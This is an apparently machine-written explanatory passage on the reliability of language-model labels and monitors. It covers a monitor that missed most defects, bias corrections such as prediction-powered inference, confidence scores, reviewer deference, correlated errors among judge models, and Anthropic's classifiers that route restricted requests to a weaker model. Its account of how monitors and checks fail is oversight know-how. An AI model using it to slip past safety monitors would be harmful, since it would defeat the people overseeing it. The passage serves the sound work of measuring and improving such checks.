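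In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring kinds of defect, of which the monitor had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). Pooling the batches gave the rough figure of 18% behind the paper's title. In a batch of 100 conversations, the monitor flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects, including orders placed without a clear confirmation and items in the cart that nobody had asked for. Readers can only spot such mistakes by comparing several turns of the conversation.

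This result does not show that a language model can detect only one defect in five, because the model did not decide which conversations failed. The model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass-or-fail gate ignored the scores and notes, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, of which 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice", the closest category it had. The gate passed all 220 conversations.

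Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. This would presumably catch more defects but might produce many false alarms. The model wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 without seeing the model's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). People miss defects too, and the samples may differ, but the gap is large enough that someone should measure the specificity of the notes before relying on them.

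The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot rescue a reported rate of zero. With $p = 0$ the formula becomes

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

When a monitor that does better than chance flags nothing, correcting its reported rate for sensitivity and specificity gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, whatever the true defect rate. When the monitor does flag something, the correction at least indicates the scale of the problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56% if sensitivity is 18% to 22% and specificity is 95% to 100%. They treat this only as an illustration because they did not measure specificity and their sensitivity figures refer to kinds of defect, not individual conversations.

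When a monitor flags nothing, the result can still limit the plausible defect rate if the monitor's sensitivity is known. By the rule of three, no flags in 100 conversations means, with 95% confidence, that the monitor flags at most about 3% of conversations in the long run. If it catches at least 20% of the defective ones, then at most about $3\%/0.20 = 15\%$ are defective. In this batch, however, the monitor caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so its sensitivity to them could well be zero. If so, and if it raises no false alarms, it would flag nothing whether 1% or 90% of conversations were defective.

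To get a useful upper limit on the defects a monitor misses, people can read a random sample of the conversations it passed. If they find no defects in 100 of them, at most about 3% of the passed conversations have a defect that such readers would notice, however poor the monitor is.

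## What do labelling errors do to conclusions drawn from the labels?

Researchers usually use a language model's labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's supporters are more hostile than another's, or whether a reading programme improves pupils' essays. If the model's error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by the factor given in the previous section. If the error rates differ between the groups, the labels can show a difference that does not exist, hide a real one or reverse it, even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

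### A false difference from accurate labels

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts by supporters of party A and 10,000 by supporters of party B, and a model labels each post as hostile or not. The model finds 95% of the hostile posts in each group. It wrongly flags 2% of the non-hostile posts by A's supporters and 10% of those by B's, perhaps because B's supporters use sarcasm more often. The table shows what the researcher would measure, on average, in three situations.

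| Truly hostile, A | Truly hostile, B | Labelled hostile, A | Labelled hostile, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20.6% | 27.0% | A difference appears |
| 27% | 20% | 27.1% | 27.0% | A real difference vanishes |
| 24% | 20% | 24.3% | 27.0% | The difference changes direction |

About 94% of labels are correct in every row. The false difference of 6.4 points in the first row has a 95% margin of error of only ±1.2 points, so it would be highly statistically significant.

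The same thing happens in a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with other variables. Let $V$ be the correct label, $\hat V$ the model's label and $\Delta = \hat V - V$ the error. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, restate a long-known result for the case where the label is the outcome:

$$\beta_{\text{machine}} = \beta_{\text{true}} + \lambda$$

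Here $\lambda$ is the coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables. In the first row of the table, the average error is +0.6 points for party A and +7.0 for party B, so $\lambda$ is 6.4 points. The overall error rate does not appear in the formula.

If the label is an explanatory variable, wrong labels mix the groups being compared. Suppose hostile posts get 10 shares on average and other posts get 4. If 70% of the flagged posts and 5% of the unflagged ones are truly hostile, the flagged posts average 8.2 shares and the rest 4.3, so the measured gap is 3.9 shares when the true gap is 6. This assumes the errors are unrelated to sharing. If the model tends to flag popular posts by mistake, the measured gap could be too large.

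A less accurate model can therefore distort a conclusion less than a more accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether an antibiotic causes an adverse reaction, using 10,000 patient records and three artificial annotators. The true coefficient was 1.0, meaning the drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7. The first annotator flipped 15% of labels at random and gave a coefficient of 0.62. The second was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of reactions among treated patients and 1% among the others. It gave a coefficient of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. The third had roughly the reverse pattern of errors and an accuracy of 93.8%, and gave a coefficient of 1.43.

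Errors tied to the person or group described are common in practice, as the tests with dialects and names showed. They can also come from what a model learned about a person in training. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave job applicants with thin qualifications the names of famous people, which raised two models' leadership ratings by 0.22 and 0.28 points. Prior information about a person affected the ratings only where the text gave no evidence; where the two conflicted, the ratings matched the text. A study of fame and leadership based on such ratings would find a link that came from the models.

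Yang and Wang also reran two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight language models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, in which human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. Every model's labels gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original. The other study had found that Russian state television mentions the country's officials more in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowdworkers, who also make mistakes, so the reanalysis cannot show which result is right. But a researcher who had used only one model would not have known that other models gave the opposite result.

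### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often ordinary research tasks go wrong in this way. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including the stance of tweets, the ideology of party manifestos and the politeness of online requests. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every comparison once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and checked whether the two results agreed at the usual 5% significance level.

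| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, where human labels show no difference | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed, where human labels show a difference | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Wrong direction, where human labels show a difference | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference. For GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, it is about 31%, the average of 26.3% and 36.0%. By this measure, labels from the smallest models were hardly better than random ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

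Better labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions on average, but on one task the conclusions were wrong half the time even though the labels had an F1 of 0.93. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict this risk, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to unreliable conclusions. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable.

A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a true difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures are high partly because there were so many attempts. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 combinations,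 and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would almost certainly produce a false positive. With only the seven best models, the false-positive figure was still 69.7%. A reader who sees one model and one sensible prompt in a published paper cannot tell how many others the researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the models and prompts in advance and report the results for all of them.

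The 31% figure probably overstates the harm somewhat, because it counts nearly identical results as errors when they fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, such as a p-value of 0.049 from human labels and 0.051 from the model's. However, the risk of error remained high for results far from the threshold, and the estimates were stable in checks that allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

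A more serious limitation is the age of the models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Their answers could also be at most 20 tokens long, which left no room for written reasoning. Newer models label some kinds of text far better. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 18 tasks using macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes. The best model scored 92.5 out of 100 on figurative language, up from GPT-4's 17.5 in 2023. But the best score on the ideology of short statements rose only from GPT-4's 60.0 to 65.3, and no language model scored above 31.4 on empathy in peer-support conversations, which is less than random guessing would score.

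Ibrahim and Zaki tested the labels but not the conclusions drawn from them, so the risk of a wrong conclusion with the best models of late 2026 is unknown. It is presumably well below 31% for figurative language, but there is little reason to expect the same for empathy. Somewhat newer models still have the problem. Ludwig and colleagues related stock returns to whether a model labelled a news headline good or bad for the company. They used nine prompts with each of five models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the choice of model and prompt changed the size and even the direction of the estimates.

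### Repairing the estimate with a small random sample

A researcher can correct these conclusions without knowing why the model makes its mistakes. The procedure takes four steps, shown here for the two parties in the first row of the earlier table:

1. The model labels all the posts. It flags 20.6% of those by supporters of party A and 27.0% of those by supporters of party B.
2. The researcher draws 200 posts at random from each group, and people label them without seeing the model's answers.
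3. In each sample, the researcher subtracts the model's share from the human share. Suppose people call 40 of B's 200 posts hostile and the model flags 54. The average correction is then −7.0 points. For A, the counts are 40 and 41, a correction of −0.5 points.
4. The researcher adds each correction to the model's figure for the whole group. This gives 20.1% for A and 20.0% for B, and the false difference is gone.

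This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which the previous section used for a single share. With $N$ machine labels and $n$ human ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(V_j - \hat V_j\big)$$

It works because the average machine label enters twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, both averages estimate the same quantity in the population, so the model's bias cancels and only the average human label remains. This is true for any model, however bad. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise, because the variance is roughly

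$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V-\hat V)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)}{N}$$

We now need the small sample only to measure the errors. If the model is usually right, most of the differences $V - \hat V$ are zero, and a few hundred cases are enough to estimate their average fairly well. For the two parties, where the true difference is zero, the three possible analyses compare as follows.

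| Analysis | Difference found, on average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 6.4 points | ±1.2 |
| 200 human labels per group | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Machine labels with the correction | 0 | ±4.8 |

The corrected interval is four times as wide as the one from machine labels alone, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty. If the parties really differed by 6 points, the corrected analysis would detect the difference about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time using the human labels alone.

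With a poor model, human labels alone can be more precise, as they were for the platform's rare violations. If 20% of posts are hostile, this happens once the model gets more than about 16% of posts wrong, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. A later version of the method, described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), therefore multiplies every machine label by a weight $\lambda$. At zero, only the human labels count, and at one, the formula is the one above. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the best weight:

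$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)}$$

The weight is close to zero if the machine labels give little information about the human ones. If the samples are large enough to estimate the weight well, the corrected result is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

### Two relatives and their assumptions

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects each label before the analysis:

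$$\tilde V_i = \hat V_i + \frac{R_i}{q_i}\big(V_i - \hat V_i\big)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the probability the researcher set for selecting that text for human labelling. The researcher then runs the planned regression on the corrected labels $\tilde V$ instead of the model's labels $\hat V$. For a post that the model wrongly flagged and that had a 2% chance of selection, the corrected label is $1 + 50 \times (0-1) = -49$. This value makes no sense as a label for one post, but it cancels the false flags on about 49 similar posts that nobody checked, so the average comes out right. The selection probabilities can differ between texts, so people can check difficult texts more often. However, a few texts with large weights can make the result unstable. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that the method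 did worse than prediction-powered inference on a misinformation dataset, and suggests that this instability may be the cause.

Ludwig and colleagues use two ordinary regressions. The first relates the model's labels to the variables of interest in the full dataset. The second relates the model's errors to the same variables in the validation sample, and its coefficients estimate the bias $\lambda$ from the regression formula above (not the weight in prediction-powered inference). Subtracting them from the first regression's coefficients gives the corrected coefficients.

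The methods differ mainly in what they require of the sample:

| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | The human-labelled cases are a random sample from the same population as the rest |
| Design-based supervised learning | Every text had a known chance, above zero, of getting a human label |
| Ludwig and colleagues | The validation sample is random, and the researchers would trust its labelling procedure if they could afford to apply it to every text |

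A researcher who checks only the first 200 posts, or only those that look odd, violates the assumption in the first row. None of the methods requires the model to be accurate or its errors to be random, but in their basic form they all require the human labels to be correct. If B's sarcasm also misleads the annotators, the corrected estimate will contain their mistake. The correction is equally useless where nobody has defined the category, as with DEI in the grants case.

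*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of using trusted labels. Any such method needs assumptions about how the measurements' errors are related. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that the errors of different models or prompts can be treated as independent, because models share much of their training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. They advise anyone without a validation sample to collect one.

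### Is the model worth keeping?

Baumann and colleagues concluded that researchers who have human labels for a random sample are often better off analysing only those labels. They tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they existed left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections lowered this rate. One correction, which has people label the texts that the model has probably got wrong and then adjusts for that selection, brought it down to about 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed true differences much more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Analysing 100 randomly sampled human labels alone often prevented false positives better than the corrections did, and analysing 1,000 gave the lowest overall risk of error of any approach,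 about 20%.

Ludwig and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using descriptions of bills in the US Congress, whose topics trained annotators had already labelled. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all and used the human labels for 250 of them to correct the estimates. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For every combination of topic, variable, model and prompt, the corrected estimates had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

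The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Analyses of the uncorrected mixture miss few true differences partly because they find differences so readily, including false ones. An analysis that always reported a difference would miss none. The fairer comparison is with the same human labels used alone, and the two studies do conflict on that comparison. They also used different measures, since Baumann and colleagues counted significance decisions, while Ludwig and colleagues measured the distance from the true coefficient, which can fall without changing many decisions.

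The studies also differed in how much of the data humans had labelled. In the study of bills, 250 human labels covered 5% of the data, so machine labels could add a lot of information. In the other study, 1,000 human labels covered 10% to 70% of the data, depending on the dataset, and at 70% a model can add little. Many of that study's tasks were also harder than sorting bills by topic. The guarantee that a weighted correction does at least as well as human labels alone applies to large samples, and with 100 labels the weight is only a rough estimate.

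More recent results support a modest benefit. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for 10% of each group in randomised experiments. Adding AI predictions and other information reduced the variance by 15.3% to 45.6% across fourteen outcomes. This is equivalent to having 18% to 84% more human labels, far less than the thousandfold increase in data that machine labelling seems to offer. Using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can also affect precision, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

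For most studies, it is sensible to pay for human labels on a random sample first, then add machine labels if they are accurate and many texts remain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The researcher should choose the analysis before seeing the results. Ludwig and colleagues point out that after the correction every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, which removes much of the scope for manipulation. But the estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher who tries fifty models and prompts can pick an estimate that happens to favour their hypothesis.

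### Comparing many groups at once

A single correction estimated for all the texts together can make comparisons between groups worse. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, originally written in nine languages. Experts had marked which of 19 values, such as security or care for nature, each sentence appealed to. The main classifier combined small fine-tuned networks and returned a probability for each value.

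Whether the totals were right depended only on the cut-off. At 0.5, the classifier found 39% too few mentions of values, and at the cut-off with the best macro-F1, it found 28% too many. Yeste and Rosso then set a cut-off for each value so that the classifier flagged that value as often as the experts had in a separate validation sample. This brought the total within 1% without meaningfully lowering macro-F1.

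Even when the totals were correct, the measured differences between languages were about 40% too small. The measured differences between manifestos and news were the right size, but only because two errors cancelled. Missed sentences made the differences smaller, while extra false positives in the genre where a value was more common made them larger. For example, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences as expressing concern for the welfare of others, compared with 2.8% of news sentences. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both genres, corrected only the error that made differences smaller. As a result, it turned a true difference of 10.2 points for this value into an estimate of 30.4.

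Correcting each language with its own human-labelled documents gave the best results. Of the 126 language differences that were significant in the expert labels, prediction-powered inference found 86%, simple counts found 49% and the human-labelled documents alone found 74%, so the classifier added something to the human labels. The correction worked well with about 58 labelled documents per language. With about 22, it did somewhat better than simple counts on the clearest differences, and with about six it did worse.

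Yeste and Rosso also tried labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model from 2024. When prompted with examples, it overcounted values by 61% to 86%. It also reversed one comparison between manifestos and news. The experts found appeals to excitement and novelty more often in manifesto sentences, by 4.8 percentage points, while the model found them more often in news sentences, by 3.2 points. A current model might well do better, but checking it would still mean comparing its labels with the experts' labels.

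The 86% measures agreement with the experts, and a separate team of experts labelled each language. The teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones, so some of the language differences that the correction recovered may be differences between the teams.

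## When should a label be acted on, and when should a person decide?

Methods such as prediction-powered inference correct a total but don't show which labels are wrong. Moderators and hospitals act on one case at a time, so they need to know how likely each label is to be right. They also have to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a message breaks the platform's rule. Removing the message is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability $p$. If a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$, removal has the lower expected cost when

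$$(1-p)\,c_F < p\,c_M$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $c_F < p\,(c_F + c_M)$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual cut-off. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Suppose ten messages each have a 10% chance of breaking the rule. On average, removing them all causes nine false alarms and leaving them all up causes one miss, so the expected harm is the same. The platform should therefore remove messages whose probability of breaking the rule is just above 10%, even though nearly nine in ten of them are harmless.

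Sending the message to a person is a third option. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 10, a miss 90 and a review 2, and that the reviewer is always right. The expected loss is lowest if the message is left up without review when $90p < 2$, which means $p$ below about 0.02, and if it is removed without review when $10(1-p) < 2$, or $p$ above 0.8. Messages in between should go to a person. With these losses, a review helps most at $p = 0.1$, where it prevents an expected loss of 9, compared with 5 at $p = 0.5$. Many teams instead send people the cases closest to 50%.

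The rule requires $p$ to be a real probability for the platform's own traffic. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half violations, and it gives a message a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real messages break the rule, the odds have to be divided by 99. That leaves 1 to 11, or about 8%, and the platform should leave the message up. (This assumes that violations and harmless messages look the same in both places.)

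A developer with enough labelled cases from real traffic can choose a cut-off without using probabilities, by trying each one on the validation sample and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. This still requires a score that ranks violations above harmless messages.

### How well confidence scores predict errors

A developer can get a confidence score from the probability of the label's token, from a confidence figure in the model's output, or from how often repeated answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these scores are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence figure in its output is not, or the reverse.

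*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared such scores on four classification tasks, including film review sentiment and question topics. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model. AUROC is the probability that a correct label gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Cost is relative to producing the label alone.

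| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| A random number | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

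None of these scores is good enough for the cost rule as it stands. Even the best one ranks a wrong label above a correct one nearly a third of the time. The random number had a lower calibration error than all but one of the real scores, which shows how poorly calibrated those scores were. It also shows that a low calibration error alone does not make a score useful.

Stated confidence also takes very few values. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight, from 60% to 98%, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. When the classifier abstained on 23.6% of the reviews, it was right on 97.9% of the rest. To reach at least 98%, it had to abstain on 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. Having so few values is a bigger problem when the threshold for removing a message is low. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should leave a message up only when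 the model's stated confidence that it is harmless is above 99%. If the model never states more than 98%, the platform would remove every message.

Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each possible digit by its token probability, which increased the number of distinct values from eight to at least 630. The classifier could then reach 98% accuracy by abstaining on 28.1% of the reviews. Ranking improved only slightly, to an AUROC of 0.670, and the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

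A score that takes only a few distinct values can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarise a score by plotting accuracy against the share of cases rejected and measuring the area under the curve. Agreement among four repeated answers allows only a handful of cut-offs, but many published programs draw straight lines between them, as if a developer could choose any point in between. Agreement ranked first of five methods when measured this way, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues counted only the cut-offs that exist.

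Stated confidence beat token probability in these tests, whereas Proboszcz and Cichosz had found token probability better for ranking medical abstracts. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers read the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The change clearly reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A developer should therefore read token probabilities in the prompt that produces the label, and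 test the score in that same form.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share or probability of answer $k$. Entropy is zero when all the probability falls on one answer. For a classifier with two labels, entropy adds no information to the probability of the more likely label, because both rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. Entropy also doesn't show which label is more likely, so a message with a 5% chance of breaking the rule has the same entropy as one with a 95% chance.

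Entropy can't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested this on factual and medical questions with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled several answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. For one model, many questions had an entropy of almost zero, and a good number of those answers were wrong. No cut-off can separate answers with identical scores, so if a tenth of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, the error rate can't fall below about 10%, however strict the cut-off. In one test on biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues tuned the cut-off to meet a strict error limit, but the error rate on new questions stayed well above that limit.

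Adding a second score usually helped. This score came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer would be right. The classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and it helped least on the hardest questions. It is unclear how far larger models share the problem, but Gemma-4-31B gave wrong answers with near certainty in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that size alone does not remove it.

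A developer can use a validation sample to correct a model's calibration. If 12 of every 100 messages that the model calls harmless with "95% confidence" turn out to be violations, the developer assigns messages with that score a 0.12 probability of being violations, which is above a threshold of 0.1. The correction may not carry over to other inputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested extra training that improves calibration. The confidence score was the average confidence stated in repeated answers that agreed. Calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on data like the training data, but was still 18.2 points on other data, down from 30.5. Recalibration also does not change how cases are ranked, so it cannot separate confident mistakes from correct answers with the same score. The next section explains what limit on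 errors a developer can prove despite an imperfect score.

### What reviewers do with a machine's label

The cost calculation assumed a reviewer who is always right, but a fallible one can still be worth paying. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of harmless messages. At $p = 0.1$, the expected cost is 2 for the review, 1.8 for misses and 0.45 for false alarms, or 4.25 in total, compared with 9 without a review. If the classifier labels the message "harmless" and the reviewer always accepts its label, the expected cost rises to 11, because the platform pays 2 for the review and the expected cost of errors is still 9.

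Experiments show that people tend to adopt labels suggested by a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to mark themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and a control group saw none. The suggestions did not save time. In the main dataset, people with suggestions took an average of 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the difference. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

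The themes were open to interpretation, so annotators could honestly accept a suggested label they would not have chosen on their own. They do not seem to have been careless, since the share who failed simple comprehension checks did not change significantly. Whatever the reason, the models' scores rose significantly when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as reference labels.

Mistakes are easier to identify in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists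 did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The suggestions in that study were simulated rather than produced by a language model, and 30% of the later ones were wrong. That error rate is high for a deployed product, but not necessarily for the cases that reach a reviewer. A classifier that abstains when it is unsure sends people the cases on which its label is least reliable, so showing them the label is most harmful in those cases. There is also some evidence from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model were swayed by its wrong diagnoses.

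Asking a model to explain itself does not consistently reduce people's tendency to defer to it, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also notes that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to check. It cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what they achieved unaided, while correct advice helped them considerably.

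A more promising approach is to hide the machine's label until the reviewer has recorded a decision. This takes longer than clicking "accept", but the annotators who saw suggestions did not work faster. The platform can also mix in cases with known answers and deliberately wrong machine labels to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If they overturn only 40 of 100 such labels, about 60% of the classifier's errors on similar cases go uncorrected.

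### Why a second model is a weak check

A second model costs far less than a human reviewer, so many systems have one model check another and call in a person only when the models disagree. This misses any error that both models make.

Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so errors may well become more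 similar as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a simulated job market with real résumés, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, the share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of that gap is to be expected, since good human recruiters would also agree in rejecting unsuitable applicants. But if one model misjudges someone, another will probably not give them a fair second opinion.

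For a rare violation, the useful quantity is the share of violations that both models miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models accepting the same false claim, which works equally well for misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two models' miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose one model misses 10% of violations and the other 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of violations get past both. If the weaker model misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, the same as with the better model alone. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. At that correlation, about 2.1% of violations would get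 past both models, about four times as many as if the misses were independent.

Choosing a second model from another developer helped little. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9% of the time) as within them (9.8%), and with another way of reading the verdicts, the rate was higher across families. This is because the formula's first term depends only on the miss rates, so a second model that is more independent but less accurate can leave just as many errors undetected.

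Adding more models runs into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent votes that $k$ equally correlated judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and an unlimited number would give only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Much of this came from a shared bias toward labeling items as contradictions, which accounted for about half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong.

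One check that needs no reference labels is to ask each model the opposite question as well. A model that answers yes to both "Does this message break the rule?" and "Is this message within the rule?" must be wrong once. In an example by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check reveals those six shared errors, but the other four look like correct answers. If a model seldom contradicts itself, the check misses almost all of its errors. Disagreement between models and contradiction within one are therefore good reasons to send a case to a person, but agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

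### Anthropic's safety classifiers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check every request, to keep people from using the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a classifier detects a restricted topic in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, answers and the user sees a notice. The request is not refused or sent to a person. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files and search results that the model reads, so text that the user did not write can trigger them.

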